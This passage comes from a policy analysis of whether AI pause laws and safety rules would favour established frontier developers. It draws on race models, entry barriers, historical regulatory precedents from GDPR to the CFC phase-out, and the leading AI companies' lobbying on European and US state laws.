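where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ a measure of how much arriving early improves a company's odds, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers this comes to 8.3 percent, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of it. Under a common rule nobody can get ahead, so the contest drops out and the companies together would accept a month's delay for only 0.25 percent.

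Racing companies get from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that beats top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. The 75 percent is an assumption from the AI Futures Project. The common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff extends the 18 months to 69 and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others only cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. If the chance under racing is assumed to be 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

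By this arithmetic, the common rule more than triples the companies' expected joint payoff. The whole gain comes from a better chance of survival. Gan leaves out revenue from customers and any savings from cheaper research. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would set it to zero, and the companies in the model would then have no reason to want the rule.

In the main example of Gan's two-country model, each country gains 1.5 units from a mutual pause, 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from lower development costs. Gan chose these values for illustration, so they show only that savings could be a substantial part of the motive for pausing. Measuring the savings for companies would require data on how much they spend on research just to keep up with competitors.

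Competition itself looks dangerous in the three-company model. Two racing companies put 11 percent of their computing power into research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four put in 95 percent and face an 81 percent chance. An established developer could use this to argue for keeping newcomers out. But if extra companies don't add to the total hazard, as Gan's main version assumes, the pace under the common rule no longer depends on the number of companies, so restricting entry would be unnecessary.

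### Standards and open-weight models

Somebody has to decide what counts as an adequate safety test, and the leading developers employ many of the people who know how to run one. If the official standard copies a leader's procedures, that leader has already done most of the work to comply, while its rivals have to rebuild their own procedures. The White House accord of September 2026 could lead to this. Its signatories (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text suggests that it may make sense to turn the measures into law later. If that happened, companies that did not sign would have to follow standards written by their largest competitors.

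Some rules are easier to manipulate than others. The AI Futures Project points out that limits on the use of computing power would apply equally to all frontier companies, and that breaches would be fairly easy to detect. It prefers a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk, but admits that companies would press the assessors for lenient results and that a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

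Uneven enforcement could change who wins the race. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models regulators who slow down any company they catch neglecting safety. A careless company slowed to half the speed of a careful one wins a third of the time, whereas it would always win if it weren't caught and no disaster struck. The companies in the model start from equal positions and face equally good inspectors. If inspectors watched newcomers more closely than the established companies that helped train the inspectors, the same penalty would protect the leaders.

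Open-weight models threaten the leaders by limiting what anyone can charge. A customer who can run a good enough model without paying its developer will not pay much for one that is slightly better. If a pause law banned the publication of powerful models, or made publishers responsible for every later modification, it would remove this competition above the threshold. A cap without such a ban could increase the competition, because open-weight developers would catch up with the cap while the leaders could not move past it. The leaders' best product would then have a free substitute.

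Openness does not always help newcomers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a theoretical market in which an established developer chooses how much of its technology to share. If entering that market is expensive enough, the developer can share everything without attracting a competitor.

Gan's three-company model includes an idealised case in which every company publishes its capability research immediately. No company can then get ahead, and they all slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Restrictions on publishing might therefore make the race faster as well as more profitable. But real companies publish late and keep much of their research to themselves, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would read whatever the companies published.

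### Barriers that already exist

A rule can keep out only competitors who would otherwise have entered. Vipra and Korinek (*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, 2023) examined how hard it already was to enter the market for foundation models, which are large models that companies can adapt to many uses. Training one is very expensive and each additional use is cheap, so the average cost falls as a company serves more customers. Training GPT-4 cost over $100 million by one estimate, and Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI's models.

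Companies trying to catch up with the leaders face obstacles besides money. Large technology companies control most of the data that people generate online. Engineers who can build a frontier model are scarce, and most already work for the leaders. The leaders have also become more secretive. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's size and design, citing competition and safety.

Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They found intense competition among less capable models, which cost less to build and are often free. They also saw one possible benefit in concentration, since a company with few rivals has less reason to rush out an unsafe product.

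*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues that customers who cannot easily switch suppliers have little power to punish a careless developer. A start-up that matched a leader's model might therefore still struggle to win the leader's customers. The paper also notes that compliance costs can reinforce concentration.

Compared with these barriers, a compliance bill of $10 million a year looks small for anyone trying to reach the frontier, because a company that can raise billions for chips can also pay for an audit. The bill is a tenth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4 and less than 1 percent of the cost of Microsoft's supercomputer.

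Delay is more expensive than compliance. Suppose a newcomer has bought $1 billion of chips that will last five years. A six-month wait for a licence wastes $100 million of their value, ten times the annual compliance bill, unless the company can use them for something else. It also has to pay its staff in the meantime, with no older product to sell. Someone worried about barriers at the frontier should probably care more about how long a regulator takes than how much the paperwork costs.

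A cap might even make entry easier. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train large models doubled roughly every ten months, which makes it increasingly expensive for a newcomer to catch up. A cap would stop that requirement from rising while chips and algorithms improved. A six-month cap would make little difference, but after several years many companies could probably afford to build a model at the cap.

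The same $10 million could matter far more to companies behind the frontier. A company that adapts an existing model for hospitals or law firms may spend less than that on all its computing, and competition is strongest in that part of the market. A pause law that covered such companies would harm competition more than one that covered only the few developers already protected by the cost of their hardware.

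## Did costly rules and moratoria in other industries favour established firms?

Some rules and moratoria favoured established firms, some did so only for a few months, and one pause came just before a wave of start-ups. Dickinson argues that, from the printing press onwards, new technologies have repeatedly provoked laws that entrench incumbents, but draws on history and theory and does not measure market share. Economists have measured the effects of a few costly rules, and their results depend heavily on what the rule restricted and how long it lasted.

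### Privacy law and the vendors behind websites

The closest digital case is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers firms of any size that process the personal data of people in the EU. These firms need a legal basis for processing the data, such as the person's consent, and regulators can fine them up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

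Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. During 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They measured concentration by summing the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares. This index is close to zero in a market of many small firms and 10,000 in a monopoly.

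| Type of vendor | Vendors per site, after 1 week | Vendors per site, after 27 weeks | Concentration, after 1 week | Concentration, after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | +0.3% | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

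Google and Facebook account for the initial rise in concentration. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Among the other vendors, concentration fell by 6.2 percent. The rise was about as large on sites that did not ask visitors for consent as on those that did, so the site owners' choices probably caused it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that business customers prefer large vendors because they expect a better product or less legal risk. Large vendors can therefore gain from a rule even if its cost, relative to size, is the same for every vendor.

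*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) found much the same among more than 110,000 websites. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics.

By the end of 2018, most of the effect had disappeared. Sites may have relaxed because regulators fined no one in this industry until December 2020. The number of vendors per site had also been growing for years. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to separate that growth from the effect of the law, and they trust the one-week results more.

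Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 websites for 32 months and counted their trackers, the pieces of vendors' software that collect data on visitors. The average rose from 16.6 to 22.8 on EU sites and from 9.3 to 19.4 on the control sites, which implies that the law left EU sites with about four fewer trackers than they would otherwise have had. Providers with a large market share accounted for 2.4 of those four. They conclude that GDPR did not increase concentration.

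Their figures also imply that smaller providers lost about 1.6 trackers per site, though that loss was not statistically significant. The two losses differ little, so it is safer to conclude that large providers gained no measurable lasting advantage than that the law hurt them more. Neither study included data on prices or revenue.

Small websites, as distinct from small vendors, seem to have suffered more than large ones over time. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) compared visits to 6,387 websites with and without the law. Visits were down 4.9 percent after three months and 10 percent after 18. The smallest tenth of sites lost 21.5 percent and the largest tenth lost 9 percent, but mid-sized sites lost less than the largest, and nearly a quarter of all sites gained visitors. Losing visitors did not necessarily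 put a site out of business. *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?* (Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, 2026) found no difference between European and American news and media sites in survival or in how much new content they published.

These markets contain thousands of firms, many of them tiny, so they resemble the businesses that build products on existing AI models more than the few companies that train frontier models. But one mechanism could also apply to frontier companies. A bank that is responsible for the safety of its AI supplier might choose OpenAI over an unknown company for the same reason that websites kept Google.

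### The missing apps

The most alarming estimate of GDPR's effects comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and releases of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so some of the apps that were never released would have found users. Using a model of the market, the paper estimates that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps.

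Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, two months before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, also subject to GDPR, had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies but thought they came too early or too late to explain the exits.

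The Oxford criticism seriously weakens the estimate of a third, but some effect probably remains. About 750,000 apps left between 19 May and October 2018, which fits either explanation. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Google's purge cannot easily explain those answers. The survey may understate the damage because it could not include developers who had already gone out of business. It is evidence that the rules kept some apps off the market, but it does not show that established developers gained, because the study did not track their market shares.

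### Proof that a drug works

American drug law has a much longer record. From 1938, manufacturers had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the agency did not object in time. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly abroad, caused thousands of birth defects. In 1962 Congress also required manufacturers to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

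The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70. Sam Peltzman blamed the 1962 drug law, and estimated in 1973 that it cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines. But the decline had begun before 1962. Chemists may already have made the easier discoveries, and thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious. Some of the drugs that never reached the market may also have been of little value.

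The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, addressed part of this problem by comparing American drug companies with British ones, which had access to the same science but faced different rules. He found that FDA regulation caused "devastating reductions in research productivity" at smaller American companies. The largest apparently benefited, because weaker competition raised their sales. The comparison is imperfect, since Britain also tightened its drug controls in the 1960s, but the study is still the best evidence from any of these industries that a rule meant to protect the public can leave the biggest firms better off.

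Patients also gained something. The FDA had outside experts review drugs approved before 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman thought that ineffective drugs had cost patients little, partly because doctors soon stopped prescribing them. That is harder to believe because so many of the products judged ineffective were still on the market.

Large companies could have gained this advantage without capturing the FDA. An approval is hard to reverse, so even an impartial agency has reason to decide faster when it knows a company's work. According to a Cato Institute brief on medical technology, supporters of approval rules also argue that approval can help lesser-known firms by giving the public confidence in their products.

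In 1984, Congress removed one of the barriers by letting makers of generic drugs rely on the original manufacturer's trials if they showed that their copy delivered the same ingredient in the same way. Generics went from about a fifth of American prescriptions to about nine tenths. Many small biotechnology companies now take a drug through the early stages of development, then sell or license it to a large company that can pay for the late trials.

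An AI law that required a long trial before every release would resemble the 1962 drug rules, because a developer with one model would pay as much per model as a developer with ten. But drug trials take years and can cost more than the laboratory research behind the drug, whereas safety tests of AI models cost far less than training them.

### Permission to compete and permission to fly

The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. It was Stigler's example of an agency that kept out newcomers. An applicant had to show that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could dispute this at a hearing. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to start a major scheduled airline and granted none. Meanwhile mergers reduced the original 16 major airlines to ten.

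The board had no power over flights within a single state, so their fares can be compared with the fares it regulated. In the mid-1970s, a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, while one from Chicago to Minneapolis, almost exactly as long, cost about $39. The established airlines attributed the difference to California's good weather and heavy traffic, but Southwest also charged low fares within Texas. The cheaper airlines had to meet the same federal safety standards as the others, so safety regulation cannot explain the difference.

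The board's rules protected the airlines' place in the market more reliably than their profits, which were not enormous. Because the airlines could not compete on price, they offered better meals and more frequent flights, often with half the seats empty.

Congress abolished the controls on airline entry and fares in 1978 but kept the safety rules. New airlines entered, average inflation-adjusted fares fell, and the rate of fatal accidents continued to decline. Many of the newcomers later failed or merged, and four airlines now carry most domestic passengers.

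Vipra and Korinek suggest that the leading AI developers may need to be regulated like public utilities, possibly with price controls. They also want to keep the market open to newcomers. The two proposals need to go together because, as the board's history shows, a regulator that protects companies from competition while setting their prices can keep those prices high.

Dario Amodei's proposal for AI draws on the safety side of aviation regulation, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and airlines. An applicant does not have to prove that the market needs another aircraft. Yet Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large passenger jets. Certification adds to the cost of competing with them, but designing a jet and building the factories would cost billions of dollars even without it. Canada's Bombardier got its C Series jet certified, but the programme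 strained its finances so much that it handed control of the programme to Airbus in 2018.

Certification does favour established manufacturers in one respect. They can modify an old design and have the FAA examine mainly the changes, while a new manufacturer has no old certificate to amend. Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was legally an amended version of an aircraft the FAA had certified in 1967. The FAA also let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety assessment.

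Two MAX crashes then killed 346 people. American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, under the same system that had made approval easier for Boeing as an incumbent. The grounding and its consequences cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, while Airbus could keep selling its competing jet.

### A pause in genetic engineering

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best-known example of scientists pausing their own work. Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not naturally have them, and the other used DNA from animal viruses. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed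 that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded, and companies mostly followed them voluntarily. Two months earlier the biochemist Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, had co-founded Genentech. Genentech and its partners produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the pharmaceutical company Eli Lilly began selling it after FDA approval in 1982. Biogen and Amgen were also founded in these years.

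The guidelines did affect who was ahead, but they helped a start-up, Genentech. They required very strict containment for work with human genes, so a competing team led by Walter Gilbert of Harvard, a co-founder of Biogen, took its insulin work to a military laboratory in England. Genentech's team had built its gene chemically, and the guidelines did not restrict synthetic genes in the same way.

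This history shows that a pause need not prevent new companies from forming, but it does not establish whether the pause helped them, because there is no similar field without a pause to compare it with. Stanford University, which managed the main patent, also made entry easier by licensing the technique cheaply to any company that wanted it. When the moratorium began, nobody was selling a product made with the technique, so there was no incumbent to protect. A laboratory that postponed an experiment lost some months and perhaps a publication, whereas a frontier AI developer that paused would still have to pay for its chips.

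### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, the company spent years opposing regulation. It also looked for substitutes, but cut back this research around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it announced its support for international limits, and the following year governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

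DuPont looks like one of Yandle's bootleggers because it stood to gain from restrictions on CFCs. CFCs were a cheap commodity whose original patents had expired, while the substitutes would sell for several times as much. Few companies had the expertise to make the substitutes, and customers had little reason to pay more for them until governments restricted CFCs.

The timing of DuPont's decision is hard to explain by profit alone. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the company would not stop making CFCs, because the evidence did not justify it. On 15 March a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and nine days later DuPont announced a complete phase-out. If profit had been the only motive, the company would not have needed to wait for the report. Its managers may have accepted the science, or feared that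 it would lead to lawsuits and a worse reputation. Having substitutes in development presumably made either motive easier to act on.

The ban worked, whatever DuPont's motives were. Governments later strengthened the protocol into a near-total phase-out, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The American rules did favour existing producers. The government gave them allowances in proportion to the amount of CFCs they had made in 1986, so a newcomer could produce CFCs only by buying somebody else's allowance. As supply shrank and prices rose, these allowances became valuable. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover the windfall. But DuPont did not capture the whole market for CFC replacements, because many electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning and some refrigerator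 makers switched to hydrocarbons.

A limit on computing power for AI could create a similar windfall if governments allocated computing power according to past use. A pause on training would differ from DuPont's case because it would leave existing AI models on sale, whereas DuPont had to give up the product it was selling.

### How close these cases come to frontier AI

| Rule | How it restricted firms | Duration | Closest equivalent for AI |
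|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Compliance costs and legal risk for firms of every size | Permanent, with little early enforcement | Duties on businesses that build on existing models |
| 1962 drug law | Expensive trials for each product | Permanent | Long trials before each model's release |
| Civil Aeronautics Board | Refusal of new competitors | 40 years | A licence that depends on whether the market needs another developer |
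| Aircraft certification | Safety approval for each design | Permanent | Safety approval for each model |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Postponement of certain experiments | About seven months, then guidelines | A voluntary pause in certain kinds of training |
| CFC phase-out | Shrinking production allowances | Permanent | A falling limit on computing power |

The market for large passenger jets is the closest match for the frontier AI market, with few producers and entry costs in the billions. Safety approval is probably a minor barrier there compared with the cost of developing a jet, and the same would be true of frontier AI if approval came quickly. Developing drugs is also very expensive, but the required trials make up a large part of the cost, which is why the 1962 law could do so much damage to small companies.

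The Civil Aeronautics Board is the most worrying precedent, because even an airline that could afford any compliance cost could not have bought its way into the market. A pause law would carry the same danger if it let an agency decide who may resume training and gave existing developers a say in the decision. A rule that applied the same safety test to every developer would be much less likely to keep new ones out.

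The recombinant DNA moratorium is the closest in form to a pause in AI development. It was short, and the scientists who called for it planned from the start to meet and decide what should follow. GDPR's effect on the vendor market mostly faded even though the law stayed in force, possibly because websites stopped expecting punishment. We therefore can't infer from GDPR that a strictly enforced pause would do as little lasting harm to competition.

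## What have the leading developers lobbied for?

Developers that wanted regulation to protect them from competition would probably ask for licences, expensive duties, and thresholds low enough to cover smaller rivals. OpenAI asked for licences in 2023. Since then, the leading developers have more often asked for weaker duties than legislators first proposed, and for one national rule instead of many state rules. Anthropic has accepted more regulation than the others, while Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have opposed much of it.

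### From licences to "disastrous"

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above some level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Critics of pause calls have cited this proposal ever since, and it resembles the controls on entry that Stigler wrote about. But Altman also said that new rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source models. A licence on those terms would at first have applied to OpenAI itself and a few others, such as Google.

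OpenAI had been asking for lighter rules in Brussels. *TIME* magazine reported in June 2023, from documents it had obtained, that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk", a category with strict duties. About a week after the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned law. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave. Wei and colleagues cite *TIME*'s report when they observe that many companies are much less supportive of AI regulation in private than in public.

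The two positions are logically compatible, since someone could consider GPT-3 harmless and still want licences required for much more powerful systems. But it is convenient for a company to want strict rules for products nobody has built and light rules for the products it sells. This part of the record supports the distraction argument more than the charge that OpenAI wanted to shut out competitors.

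By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind about approval before release. At the Senate hearing "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring it would be "disastrous". OpenAI had more competitors by then, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, so protection from them would have been worth more than in 2023. But an American licence requirement would not have bound DeepSeek, and it would have delayed OpenAI's own releases. The White House had also turned against safety rules, which gave any company that wanted its goodwill a reason to do the same. It is hard to tell which of these explanations is right, but none of them involves a consistent plan to use licences as a barrier to competitors.

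### Rules for general-purpose models in Europe

The table below shows what the companies said when a legislature proposed a binding rule, though none of the five laws in it would pause AI development. All five use the number of calculations, or operations, needed to train a model as a rough measure of its power.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (2025) | All makers of such models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; above the threshold, also safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
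| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million | A safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits and liability for catastrophic harm |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
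| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended in 2026) | As in California | Much the same as SB 53, without the protection for whistleblowers |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | As in California | Much the same as SB 53, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 |

The European computing threshold for extra duties is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue test, so it covers more models and could cover smaller companies. The European experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry efforts to weaken the law by raising that threshold and widening an exemption for open-source models. If established developers had wanted costly rules as a barrier to competitors, they would have had reason to strengthen the law instead. Industry had many opportunities to lobby, as it accounted for 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023.

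Google was among the companies that wanted the exemption for open-source software. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes its request that the law "make clear that open-source software is out of scope". Legislators largely granted this request. Google also told officials that privacy-protecting techniques would make it hard to give regulators the direct access to its data that an early draft of the law required.

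The start-up Mistral was one of the most effective lobbyists. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder and adviser, and pressed for a provision that would have exempted the company from the rules. Andreessen Horowitz later invested in Mistral. The episode fits the theory that regulation favours incumbents, since a small company had good reason to fear a fixed compliance cost, but the large American companies were lobbying in the same direction.

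In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that companies could follow to show that they complied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the law.

### California's two attempts

The California bill SB 1047 came closer to a pause than any American law since. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and allowed the state to sue violators. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, OpenAI supported the intent of some provisions, but argued that competitiveness and national security required regulation of frontier models to be "shaped and implemented at the federal level". Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would hurt start-ups and open-source developers.

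Anthropic first asked for changes. It wanted legislators to drop a planned state agency and to limit the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. After they made many of these changes, Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that hoped for a powerful regulator to keep out competitors would not have asked legislators to remove the regulator. (Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to obey the law, supported it too.)

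Critics also argued that a fixed threshold could cover routine models while missing small ones that more efficient training had made dangerous (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that it might give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies on disclosure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that it does not limit a model's capabilities. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. Google left most of the public argument to its trade associations, which objected. Andreessen Horowitz approved of the provisions for start-ups but warned that regulating AI development would entrench the biggest companies.

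OpenAI neither endorsed the bill nor openly fought it. In August 2025 it asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had joined the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI (2025) argued that federal testers could use secret information and national security expertise that no state had, and that Chinese companies would benefit from rules they were unlikely to obey. These points are reasonable, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed testing agreements with the federal institute a year before. This route would therefore have been easiest for them, a small example of how a rule could favour established developers without any threshold or fee.

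### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act began as a stricter bill than SB 53. Like SB 1047, it would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, worried in June 2025 that it could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations and so endanger smaller companies. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to small companies. Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill and later helped fund a campaign against Bores. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she obtained changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and asked for a federal law.

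Illinois then added a yearly independent audit, which the companies had avoided in the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as the most significant difference. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless testified for the bill, and the state House passed it 110 to 0. According to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), OpenAI argued that rules limited to the most capable models would let smaller companies thrive. Anthropic was one of four parties whose requests shaped the amendments, which delayed the duties on large developers until 2028, protected proprietary information and clarified who could be an auditor.

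The clearest competition-based objection came from the American Innovators Network, a start-up coalition backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. That objection is weak as stated, because only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to hire an auditor. Kudon argued more persuasively that start-ups adapting an open-weight model might count as frontier developers, which have some lighter duties, and that $500 million may soon be ordinary revenue for an AI company.

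The computing threshold will certainly catch more models. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* gives a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in mid-2026. But the revenue test should spare most new companies the heaviest duties. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, also objected to the audits, so the largest companies were on both sides. It objected on different grounds, telling legislators that there were no national standards for auditors to apply, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports.

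The laws' penalties are also small for companies this size. New York and Illinois cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 percent of revenue, and for the leading developers it is a much smaller share. Laws this mild are unlikely to change any company's market share.

In the same session, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have helped it more directly. Fortune (2026) reported that SB 3444 would have shielded frontier developers from liability when their models caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only to developers that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state relations called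 it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

According to its text from the Illinois General Assembly, the bill would have shielded only companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing. A smaller developer is less likely to face a claim on that scale, but would not have had this defence if it did. Of the positions OpenAI took in these states, this one looks most like an attempt to use the law for its own benefit.

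### Do the state laws copy what companies already do?

The three enacted laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such frameworks. A former congressional staffer, one of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues, had predicted this kind of law. The staffer said that large companies may want legislators to require what they already do, so that they need not spend more and their competitors have to match them. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a new governance framework designed to fit all three states' requirements.

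This is a real advantage, but mostly over other large companies. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to publish a framework. A rival such as xAI might have had to write or improve one, but doing so would cost far less than training a model.

Yew and Judge think the bigger problem is that safety practices can weaken the law itself. They argue that companies assure legislators that their tests are rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which makes voluntary promises look adequate. Yew and Judge say the same companies also describe the science of testing as new and immature, which makes binding rules look premature and more research look like the sensible response. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, for example, gave the immaturity of the science as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

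The argument is about how safety practices can benefit a company, whatever its reasons for adopting them. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that companies adopt them in bad faith, and they do not measure whether the tests changed any legislator's vote. Anthropic's letter is an awkward example, because the company was cautiously supporting a binding law at the time. The state laws of 2025 and 2026 also fit the argument only partly. They are compulsory, and Illinois will send in outside auditors, but each company still writes most of the framework that the auditors will judge it against.

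### The moratorium on state laws

In 2025 the AI industry campaigned for a moratorium on state regulation of AI. Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Pause campaigners also use the word "moratorium", but they mean a halt to AI development, which this proposal would not have restricted.

OpenAI had asked the Trump administration that March to override state AI laws, which it said risked "bogging down innovation". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 pending state AI bills. Andreessen Horowitz supported the ten-year bar, and the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to pass it. Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*, calling it too blunt and proposing a national transparency standard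 instead. The House passed the bar in May as part of a larger bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

Supporters of the ten-year bar argued that fifty sets of rules would hurt start-ups most, since a large company can afford lawyers in every state. This argument is sound but incomplete, and critics also use it against a pause law. A national standard would solve the problem just as well, but the bar did not include one. The bar would have freed large companies from rules on discrimination, privacy and fraud as well as catastrophic risk. If this was capture, it was the kind Carpenter and Moss call corrosive, in which an industry gets rid of rules.

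Many supporters also argued that regulation would let China win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that removing safeguards does not make a country more secure. OpenAI's letters to California used a milder form of the argument about China.

The campaign continued after the Senate vote. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and KPMG (2026) warned in August that some of them could still fall to a legal challenge or a federal law. (Anthropic has since moved some way towards its rivals, in that the federal bill it circulated in autumn 2026 would override some state laws.)

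OpenAI changed its approach after Congress failed to act. By mid-2026 it was encouraging states to pass matching laws that would together form a national standard, a strategy that OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls "reverse federalism". The company now wanted democratic governments, "not solely" the frontier laboratories, to make the critical decisions about safety. In September 2026 it published an essay called "The AI Policy Window Is Open" and endorsed four more Californian safety bills.

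Forkast's *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (2026) calls this strategy a "regulatory moat" that favours incumbents. But the same article reports that OpenAI wanted the national rules to exempt start-ups and open-weight models. Rules with that exemption would do little to keep those companies out, unless the exemption ended as soon as one of them became a serious competitor. A simpler explanation is that three states had already passed nearly identical laws that OpenAI could accept, and a different law would cost it more than another similar one.

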